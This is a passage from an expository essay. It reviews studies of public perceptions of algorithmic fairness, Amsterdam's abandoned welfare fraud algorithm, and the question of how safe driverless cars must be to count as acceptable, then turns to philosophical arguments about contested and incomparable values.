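People can also object to a tool because of the information it uses, whatever its results. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about ten inputs to COMPAS. They recruited 196 from a site for paid online tasks and 380 through a survey firm that matched its sample to the US census. Participants read that judges in Florida used a program to help decide whom to release on bail, and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it was fair to use each input. The table gives the online workers' answers.

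| Input | Share who called it fair |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

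More than half of these participants called the last five inputs unfair, although none of the ten inputs is race or gender. The census-matched sample ranked the inputs similarly but agreed less.

The team also asked about eight properties of each input, such as whether it is relevant, whether it can be measured reliably and whether people can choose it. A single statistical model used each person's ratings of these properties to predict whether that person would call the input fair. For the online workers, it was right 88 per cent of the time. Always guessing the majority verdict on each input would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, so the ratings add information. The two properties that concern discrimination did not contribute significantly to the predictions.

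Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways and disagree mostly about facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. However, participants rated an input's properties and its fairness in the same survey, and someone who dislikes an input may call it irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness hardly changed the overall distribution of property ratings. This suggests that the averages are reliable, but individual participants may still have let their views on an input's fairness affect how they rated its properties.

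### Inferring a criterion from choices and ratings

Few people have a ready opinion about false positive rates, so Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's fairness criterion from their choices. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Participants saw up to 20 screens, each showing the race, gender and true outcome of ten people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. For each screen, they chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why. An active-learning program selected the screens that would best distinguish between four fairness criteria.

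| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal meaning of a positive prediction | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had registered different expectations in advance, predicting that most people would favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

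Equal selection rates are also the easiest criterion to apply to such a screen, because a participant can count the positive predictions in each group and ignore the true outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues checked whether this affected the choices by using a version that displayed the calculated disparity under each criterion in a menu. Of the 20 people in each scenario, 17 still made choices that matched equal selection rates for crime, but only 9 did for cancer. The paper describes both results as majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

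In another version, with 50 people per scenario, the team removed equal selection rates from the candidate criteria and added two others. About half of the participants matched none of the criteria. Among the rest, the most common match was equal false positive rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. This supports the main finding, since the other criteria explain people's choices less well. But the method can only find criteria that the researchers have listed, and a participant who follows an unlisted rule may be matched to the most similar listed one.

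A separate survey asked how much accuracy people would give up for equality. One algorithm was right for 99 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women, another for 92 and 90 per cent, and a third for 86 per cent of both. Choosing the third meant accepting worse predictions for both sexes in return for equality. More people chose the most accurate algorithm for skin cancer than for flu symptoms, where mistakes matter less.

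Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, inferred fairness criteria from people's ratings and got nearly the opposite result. They studied a tool that helps US surgeons decide whether to accept a kidney for a patient. It predicts how long the patient would wait for another good offer and how likely the patient is to die before then. The team recruited 85 people online, kept 83 after attention checks and fitted its model to the ratings of 75. Participants saw ten real donors, each with ten possible recipients, the tool's predictions and the surgeons' decisions, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the tool was across age, gender and racial groups.

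The researchers adapted the three criteria to numerical predictions and fitted weights that add up to 1.

| Groups compared | Equal predictions overall | Equal predictions for the same decision | Equal decisions for the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The columns correspond to equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning. Telukunta and colleagues report a strong preference for the last two. But someone with no preference would have a weight of 0.33 in each column, and only the weights for race are far from that.

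A more serious problem is that the formula, as published, rescales the three disparities within each case so that the smallest becomes 1 and the largest becomes 0. A case with hardly any disparity can then have the same values in the model as a case with a large one. Participants never saw the criteria and could not have calculated them by eye, so the weights depend heavily on this formula.

The criteria also use the surgeon's decision as the true outcome. If surgeons rejected suitable kidneys for one group without a medical reason, a tool that predicted these biased decisions could satisfy both favoured criteria.

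Under the fitted model, the tool scores as completely fair for race and gender and completely unfair for age. The researchers regard the age gap as medically justified and recommend explaining it to the public. Yet in Freedman and colleagues' survey on kidney exchanges, age was the attribute people most often said a policy should consider. Some people may accept age as a reason to choose between two patients but still object to a large gap between the old and the young.

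### Choosing from a menu

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) explained the criteria to people and let them choose. They recruited 30 people without AI training for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Participants explored a model that rated loan applicants' credit, using a standard German data set with 20 features. They thought aloud as they chose which features to protect from unfairness, picked a criterion for each and set the largest disparity they would tolerate. They could use any of eight criteria or design their own.

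The team analysed 26 of the participants, who protected about six features each. Experts who audit this data set often protect only age, gender and foreign-worker status, but 15 participants also protected whether the applicant had a telephone. Participants paired a feature with a fairness criterion 128 times. They most often chose *counterfactual fairness* (31 times), which requires that an applicant's result stay the same if only that feature changes. They designed their own criterion 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose equal selection rates, but participants chose equal opportunity 20 times, which requires that creditworthy people in every group have the same chance of approval.

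Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different features, a pattern that researchers would miss if they looked for one favourite criterion. One participant used a different criterion for each of four features, including gender and foreign-worker status.

For the most popular pairings of a feature with an existing criterion, the average tolerated disparity was between 3 and 6 per cent, much lower than the 10 or 20 per cent that experts commonly allow. But the task did not show participants how many good applicants would lose loans, or how much accuracy the model would lose, at each limit. They might have tolerated more disparity if they had seen this.

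The descriptions of the criteria included their strengths and limitations, so the wording may have influenced participants' choices. Nine participants said that understanding the criteria took considerable time and effort. The researchers also excluded four of the original 30 participants, who thought that fairness depended on whether the model used information about an applicant's ability to repay. Their view concerned the model's inputs rather than its outcomes, much like the judgements that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected. The study therefore describes only the preferences of people who accept that fairness is about outcomes.

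### Adding questions about benefit and desert

Each criterion contains an assumption about what people deserve. Equal error rates, for example, treat everyone who would reoffend as deserving the same label, whatever their age or past. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness*, Yaghini, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people about these assumptions. Ninety-nine online workers answered 55 questions each, including which of two defendants more deserved leniency and which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. A probit model, like the one fitted to Moral Machine answers, turned each person's choices into a fairness formula. Besides the prediction and whether it came true, participants generally wanted to consider factors such as the defendant's age and criminal history. The researchers warn against relying on such answers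 alone, because a majority shouldn't decide a minority's rights.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether such questions change which criterion people choose. Their participants were 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. In the scenario, a US employment agency uses a model to decide which Black and white job seekers get a place on a coaching programme. The agency wants to give places to people who will find work afterwards.

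After seeing the model's results, 54 students chose directly among four criteria. The other 55 answered two questions that determined their criterion. They chose the table that best described who benefits from each outcome, then decided whether to compare the benefits of all job seekers or only of those able to find work after coaching.

| Share that should be equal across groups | Chosen directly | After the two questions |
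|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 19 | 6 |
| People able to find work who get a place (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 |
| All job seekers who get a place (equal selection rates) | 14 | 8 |
| All job seekers who get a place and find work | 4 | 10 |

The researchers emphasise the last row because they think this criterion best reflects the benefits in the scenario. They report a *z*-score of 3.28 for the increase from 4 to 10. The standard test on these counts gives about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance.

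The rise in equal opportunity is larger, but the layout of the questions could explain it. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so random answers would have sent about 27 of the 55 students there, and 31 ended up there. In the paper's own test, the choices were consistent with random answers (*p* = 0.64), although an even spread of sincere views would look the same. So the questions changed the results, but perhaps not by making students think about benefit and desert. A better test would have the same number of answer combinations leading to each criterion.

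The questions had no detectable effect on how fair students found the agency's decisions. Students who had calculated a larger gap between the groups rated the decisions less fair, by about 0.6 points for every ten percentage points of difference. Since each criterion always produced the same gap, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the gap from that of the criterion.

The gaps published by Kandul and colleagues also can't all be right. They report that 88 per cent of white job seekers got a place, 69 per cent got a place and found work, and 78 per cent of those able to find work got a place. These figures would require more people who got a place but didn't find work than there were people unable to find work. Since 69/88 is 78 per cent, the last figure may be the share of people with a place who found work, which measures how often selection correctly predicts success. If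 researchers can confuse these two criteria, survey participants who have just learned them probably will too.

### The people, the setting or the display

Differences between participants explain little of the disagreement so far. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant variation by gender, race, age, education or politics, but their samples were too small to rule it out. In the crime scenario, the answers of 82 per cent of white participants and 72 per cent of the others matched equal selection rates, a gap that could easily be chance. None of the studies recruited people whom the tool in question had judged, and that experience may matter more than any of the recorded characteristics.

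The setting probably has some effect. When the menu displayed the disparities, many more people made choices that matched equal selection rates for crime than for cancer. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because if one group has more skin cancer than another, flagging the same share of both means missing tumours in one group or treating healthy people in the other.

The evidence is strongest that the display affects people's choices. According to Kandul and colleagues, a study of bail by Harrison and colleagues found that a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy or equal selection rates. Srivastava and colleagues also asked about defendants, but the answers of 80 per cent of their participants matched equal selection rates. For skin cancer, the figure was 73 per cent when participants had to compare the predictions themselves, but 45 per cent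 when the screen showed the calculated disparities. The Zurich experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned students from one population to the two procedures, within one setting, and their choices differed.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by randomly assigning several settings and displays within one large, varied sample. If people's preferred criterion still changed with the display, their answers would be a poor measure of a settled public view. A designer could still use the answers to learn which arguments and examples people find persuasive.

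### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to judge the fairness of a welfare fraud algorithm with real applicants. Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. An algorithm had played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal in which tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. In Rotterdam, a model had targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city had never tested whether it flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

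Amsterdam wanted an open model that would not disadvantage vulnerable groups. The result, Smart Check, used 15 data points to label social assistance applications as worth investigating or not. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model was trained on historical data and enforcement staff checked its labels. The city scheduled a live pilot for April to July 2023, after which it would decide whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's residents.

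Tests revealed bias before the pilot, and the city revised the model. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review's article, which the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that officials found the system neither fair nor effective enough, although they had followed recommended practices and spent heavily. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on real applicants.

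A correction based on past data can fail in use because new applicants differ from old ones. It can also miss groups it wasn't designed for, since a model can have equal error rates for two nationalities but unequal ones for men and women. Live testing was therefore worthwhile, and it gave the city a reason to stop before adopting the model permanently.

Equal error rates are also especially hard to check in fraud detection. If staff investigate only the applications that the model flags, they never learn how many fraudulent ones it missed, so the false negative rate stays unknown. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would let staff estimate it, but would also put innocent applicants through the scrutiny that the model was supposed to spare them. Historical data don't solve the problem, because past labels depend on whom staff chose to investigate and what they considered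 suspicious.

Amsterdam's decision was simpler because its model was not effective enough. A city might accept some disparity if a model caught much more fraud or spared many people an investigation, but it would have to decide how much those gains justified. It has little reason to accept any disparity from a model that does neither well enough. Amsterdam stopped using the algorithm, an option that was not available to participants who had to pick the more discriminatory of two algorithms or the best of four criteria.

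## How safe a driverless car must be to count as acceptable

Crashes are easier to count than undetected fraud, so regulators of driverless cars can treat acceptability as a threshold on a measured risk, such as deaths per billion miles. This threshold concerns how often a car may hit anyone, whereas crash dilemmas are about whom it should hit. Choosing the threshold is a judgement, which researchers have tried to base on accident records and surveys, while British law sets the threshold without using either.

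### Acceptable risk in the accident record

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, looked for the threshold in historical statistics. Starr assumed that society arrives, through trial, error and correction, at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, past death rates show what people accept. In this method, called *revealed preference*, an analyst infers what people want from what they do, much as Stewart and colleagues inferred weights from the old lung rules.

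Starr compared the risk of death from several activities with their estimated benefits. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. The public also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. That ratio would matter for driverless cars because passengers choose to ride in them, while pedestrians are exposed to the risk involuntarily.

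Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the benefit raised to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only three points because they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risks.

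Accident records also don't show whether people accept a risk or simply have no alternative. Someone with no bus to work may drive however high the death rate is. The method sets a low standard for driverless cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that the cars would be acceptable as soon as they were as safe as human drivers, provided they brought at least the same benefits.

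### What people say they accept

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 by asking people directly, a method called *expressed preference*. Their 76 participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, judged 30 activities and technologies. Participants who thought an activity was too risky had to say how many times safer it should be to be acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 online workers in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

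In the original study, half of all judgements called for the activity to be safer, which contradicts Starr's premise. In the repeat, the share was 26 per cent, but participants still wanted motor vehicles to be much safer. Those who had first rated the benefits of each activity wanted them to be 4.7 times safer on average, and those who had first rated the risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer.

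These figures are geometric means, so they may not match any participant's answer. If half of a group is content with the present risk, which counts as 1, and the other half wants it to be 62 times lower, the geometric mean is 7.9. Participants also wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer but asked for almost no change in smoking, so the figure for any one activity deserves little weight.

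The 1978 study's more lasting result came from asking participants to rate the qualities of each activity's risk on nine scales. The ratings fell into two clusters. One, *dread*, covered risks that are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other covered risks that are new, involuntary, delayed or poorly understood. Together, the two clusters helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. In later studies, lack of control was also part of the dread cluster.

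A driverless car scores badly on several of these scales. In the 2013 survey that Fox-Glassman and Weber report, people rated motor vehicles 4.4 out of 7 for control and 2.6 for dread. They rated commercial aviation, where passengers can do nothing, 2.7 for control and 4.5 for dread. Someone who moves from the driver's seat to the back of a driverless car gives up control to a new technology. The 1978 findings suggest that this person would find the same chance of dying less acceptable.

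### How much safer than a human driver?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) compared the risks people accept from human driving and from driverless cars, without asking how many times safer driverless cars should be. They divided 499 people in China into two groups. One group judged a series of death rates from human driving, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the other judged the same rates from driverless cars. For each rate, participants chose an answer ranging from "never accept" to "fully accept".

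The researchers then fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. Half of each group accepted about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers but only 0.5 from driverless cars, a ratio of 4.2. The ratio averaged 4.7 across acceptance levels from 30 to 80 per cent. When Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea, the average was 5.5. The researchers summarise these results as a demand for driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, or to cause 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths.

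China's actual road death rate was 188 per million, 376 times the rate that half of the participants accepted from driverless cars. Most of that gap is unrelated to automation, because participants also wanted human driving to be about 90 times safer than it is. The ratio of 4.2 compares the two rates that people would accept, both far below the actual rate. A regulator who requires driverless cars to be four times as safe as today's drivers is therefore applying the ratio to a death rate that the participants had rejected.

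Liu, Wang and Vincent tested the multiple in another way, by telling 120 young South Koreans about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated its risk about as acceptable as a comparable group rated that of an ordinary taxi (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but they felt more fear and dread of the driverless taxi. The researchers did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, so a lower multiple might have been enough.

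In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans for the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with the average driver, that would persuade them to ride in a driverless car. Only 11 per cent would ride in one that was 10 per cent safer. People who rated their own driving highly demanded a safer car, and most participants thought they drove very well. The median participant believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

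Some people could have misread the first question, so Shariff and colleagues then asked 1,925 online workers to give the safety they required as a rank among drivers. The average participant wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent. Telling participants that most drivers overrate themselves made them rate their own driving lower and demand less of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded of driverless cars.

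| What people judged | Resulting bar for a driverless car |
|---|---|
| Acceptable death rates | 4.7 times (China) or 5.5 times (South Korea) as safe as the human driving they would accept |
| Acceptable injury rates | 2.4 times (China) or 4.0 times (South Korea) as safe as the human driving they would accept |
| Acceptable death rates, set against actual ones | 376 times (China) or 38 times (South Korea) as safe as existing roads |
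| Lowest rank they would ride with | Safer than 79% of drivers (United States) |

A driverless car can crash much less often than the average driver and still rank below most drivers in safety. Suppose nine drivers in ten have one crash per million miles and the tenth has 31, so that the average is four. A car with two crashes per million miles has half the average rate, yet it is safer than only one driver in ten. Real drivers may differ less than this, but converting a rank into a crash rate requires knowing how much they differ.

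### Accepting a risk and justifying it

All these surveys measure acceptance. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017), the philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes acceptance from *ethical acceptability*, which depends on whether the moral problems a technology raises have a satisfactory answer.

Suppose a driverless fleet would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60. Deaths among people in cars would fall from 70 to 20, but deaths among pedestrians would rise from 30 to 40. Most residents travel by car and might well accept the change. Pedestrians could still object that they are being put at greater risk to make other people safer, and that objection would stand even if a poll favored the change.

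A risk can also be justifiable before people accept it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, estimated that allowing driverless cars as soon as they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This is partly because the cars would improve faster once they were on the road. By this argument, waiting for the fivefold improvement that most survey respondents insist on would lead to many avoidable deaths.

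Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that people overreact to driverless-car crashes, so an early launch could turn the public against the technology. This prediction could be wrong, but RAND must still answer it, because the cars save lives only if people use them. Survey results therefore matter to the ethical argument as evidence of a policy's consequences. Taebi treats empirical and ethical inquiry as complementary and suggests combining them through *wide reflective equilibrium*, a method of adjusting moral principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories until they fit together.

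### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires employers to reduce many risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, rather than to a fixed threshold. Courts trace this test to a 1949 ruling about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

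Suppose an update to a driverless fleet would cost £5 million and prevent two deaths, and the operator values preventing each death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the update, since its cost exceeds the £4 million benefit. Under the British test, the operator would probably have to install it, because a cost only 1.25 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the update cost £200 million, the operator could probably refuse. The law sets no exact ratio, so cases between these extremes are harder to decide.

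The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set two numerical limits in its guidance on nuclear power stations. It treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two limits was tolerable only if it was as low as reasonably practicable.

Liu, Wang and Vincent propose the same three bands for driverless cars, with limits based on their surveys. Half of their South Korean participants accepted a yearly risk of about 1 in 450,000 from driverless cars, and half of their Chinese participants accepted 1 in 2 million. The regulator's lower limit falls between these two figures, which suggests that it may be close to what the public accepts, though people find such small probabilities hard to judge.

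### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer with them than without them. British courts already apply the careful and competent standard to human drivers, who commit the offence of careless driving if they fall below it.

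Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) expresses a common objection to comparisons with human drivers in its title. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The British standard partly addresses this objection by leaving those people out. If the nine safe drivers in the earlier example are the careful and competent ones, a driverless car needs a rate of one crash per million miles to match them, which is 75 per cent below the average of four.

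However, nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. To calculate their crash rate, an analyst has to decide whom to exclude. Leaving out drunk drivers is easy to defend, but many otherwise careful people sometimes drive slightly too fast or when tired. Each further exclusion raises the standard the car must meet. The Act replaces a survey question with a legal description, which someone must still turn into a number or a set of driving tests.

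The safety principles are meant to guide that work. The Department for Transport called for evidence on them between June and September 2025, and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The government must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups on the principles. These groups can therefore influence the standard, although they do not vote on a number.

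### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the best record to compare with these standards. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe. Waymo bases its comparison on 271 million driverless miles, uses human crash rates from the areas where it operates, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

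An independent study supports the claim. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure.

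Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions in crash rates of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. This makes the cars about 4.2 times as safe as human drivers in Phoenix and 1.5 times as safe in San Francisco. Under a rule requiring them to be four times as safe, they would have been allowed in Phoenix but not in San Francisco.

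The surveys' best-known figure, four to five times as safe, concerns deaths, which are too rare to support a firm comparison yet. US roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three if human drivers covered Waymo's total distance. One death more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo says there was no collision and nobody was hurt. The company then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to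 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars continued to run on city streets.

If Waymo's account is right, these incidents add nothing to its crash rate. Even crashes near freeway roadworks would hardly affect the average. Suppose the cars drive one mile in every thousand there and crash on those miles ten times as often as the average human driver. With the rates in the insurers' study, the fleet's overall rate would rise only from 1.28 to 1.32 crashes per million miles. Its advantage over human drivers would shrink by one percentage point, although the danger to road workers would be severe.

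The crash rate also leaves out who faces the risk and whether they agreed to it. A passenger can decline a driverless taxi, but a road worker has no say and little control, two of the qualities that made risks less acceptable in the 1978 study. Because a fleet shares software, a fault in how it interprets a road closure can send several cars into the same place before anyone corrects it, whereas a human driver who misreads the closure makes only one mistake. A count of past crashes gives little indication of how many people such a fault could harm at once.

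Britain's Act requires a driverless vehicle to travel legally as well as safely, so trying to pass a police roadblock would count against it even on an empty road. Under the test of reasonable practicability, an 82 per cent reduction in injuries elsewhere would not excuse Waymo from keeping its cars out of road closures if it had an affordable way to do so.

California's ban is therefore compatible with Waymo's figures. It applies to the places where the incidents happened and leaves the city service running. The ban may also put some passengers at greater risk, because they will make the same freeway journeys with human drivers. Whether that risk outweighs the danger to road crews depends on Waymo's crash rate on freeways, which cannot be determined from an average over all its miles. The insurers' institute also wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. Koopman (2023), in *How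 safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the leading ethical issue is who decides what is safe enough, and on what data.

### Scoring what the crash rate omits

In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues tried to put the missing concerns into a score using *multi-criteria decision analysis*, which rates each option on many criteria, then weights and combines the ratings. Nineteen experts at a workshop in February 2020 considered four schemes: no driverless cars, unregulated driverless cars, regulated cars that anyone could own, and regulated cars that only commercial fleets could own.

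The experts rated 13 harms and eight benefits. Besides road deaths, the harms included traffic delays, isolation, lost driving jobs, damage to particular communities and the loss of mobility when older people have to stop driving. The experts judged the existing system the most harmful. Regulated fleets had the fewest harms and the greatest benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership.

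The list of criteria helped produce this ranking. Two of the eight benefits were oversight with accountability and an appropriate role for government, which a regulated scheme has almost by definition. The panel did not rate the benefits of the existing system, because that system was the baseline. Injuries to pedestrians could count twice, once as a harm to other people and again as a benefit if the number of injuries fell.

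The experts rated the harms and benefits first on a four-point scale and then on a ten-point scale, with similar results. They saw the first results before giving the second ratings, so the agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Most of the panel also co-wrote the paper. They came from fields such as engineering, philosophy and political science, and they acted as proxies for everyone else. A panel of truck drivers might have given lost driving jobs a very different weight.

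## Whether contested values fit on one scale

Dubljevic and colleagues' panel rated road deaths, lost driving jobs and isolation on the same ten-point scale. Critics of such scales argue that people who disagree about fairness may be judging different qualities, that some options cannot be ranked exactly, and that some things should never be traded.

### Disputes about what fairness means

Suppose two residents of the hypothetical town with winter power cuts both think a fair plan keeps the longest outage short. One would pay $2,000 to shorten it by an hour, and the other would pay $5,000. They disagree about an amount, and a weight can represent each view. But if one thinks power should go first to the districts that paid for the grid, and the other thinks every household needs enough to keep warm, they disagree about what fairness is, and measuring outages more accurately won't resolve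 that.

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes about meaning never end even though both sides have good arguments. Gallie imagined teams playing a game like skittles, with no points system and no official judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays the game best.

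A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets seven conditions:

- It expresses approval of an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and understands something of their criteria.
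- All sides trace their use to a shared model, such as an original team whose play they all admire.
- Competition between the sides plausibly helps to keep the achievement alive or improve it.

The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two different things. Gallie admits that no real example fits all seven conditions perfectly, but he considers social justice a good one. Some people think justice means giving people what they have earned, while others think it means providing everyone who cooperates with the necessities of a worthwhile life, and the two residents disagree in roughly this way.

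A points system for Gallie's game would have to fix how much speed counts relative to direction, which is what the supporters dispute. Whoever writes a fairness formula likewise takes a side. Pooling people's ratings doesn't avoid the problem. If half the town gives a plan 5 out of 5 because it rewards the districts that paid, and half gives it 1 because poorer homes go cold, the average of 3 wrongly suggests that people find the plan moderately fair.

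A designer could still give each side its own score, one for contribution and one for need. That would make both easier to measure, but the residents will still argue about which one should decide who loses power. Argument can still change minds. In Gallie's example, a brilliant display of speed bowling may convert a wavering supporter of another team, and even supporters who stay loyal can recognise its force.

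Some disputes that seem to be about values are really about facts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that this was true of most of the disagreement over the inputs to a bail algorithm.

### Options that no number can rank

People who agree on what fairness means may still be unable to rank two plans. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two problems. Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them, and options are *incomparable* if they can't be ranked against each other. Incommensurability goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side can't be expressed in whole numbers, even though the diagonal is obviously longer. Similarly, someone may be sure that one plan is better than another without being able to say by how many units, so incommensurability is a problem for assigning weights but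 doesn't prevent a choice.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that is harder to deal with, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the *small-improvement argument* that philosophers have built on such cases. Applied to the two careers, it runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
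2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other. That contradicts step 3, so they are not equal.
5. The original careers are therefore neither equal nor ranked one above the other.

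If a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, no numerical utility can represent their preferences. Any two numbers are either equal, which would mean indifference, or unequal, which would mean a preference. Such preferences violate completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Philosophers have explained such cases in several ways. One career may be better, although the person doesn't know which. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. "Better", like "bald", has borderline cases, so it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Chang argues that the careers may be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using an imagined series of sculptors. The series starts with Michelangelo, each later sculptor is slightly less creative than the one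 before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, so if one small step can't make two artists incomparable, he must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

If ignorance is the explanation, better information could supply the missing number. If vagueness is the explanation, a designer can pick a number from the borderline range but should acknowledge the choice. Parity is the hardest case for designers because even a range of numbers may not capture it. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that giving each option an interval of values is incompatible with parity.

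An ordinary survey would have trouble distinguishing options that are on a par from options with equal utility. Under a logit model, improving one of two equal options by 0.1 units of utility raises its share of choices from 50 to 52.5 per cent. If the options were on a par and people picked at random, the share would stay at 50 per cent. Even getting the margin of error down to 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 answers. With fewer, the analyst would probably report that the two options have equal utility.

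### Values people refuse to trade

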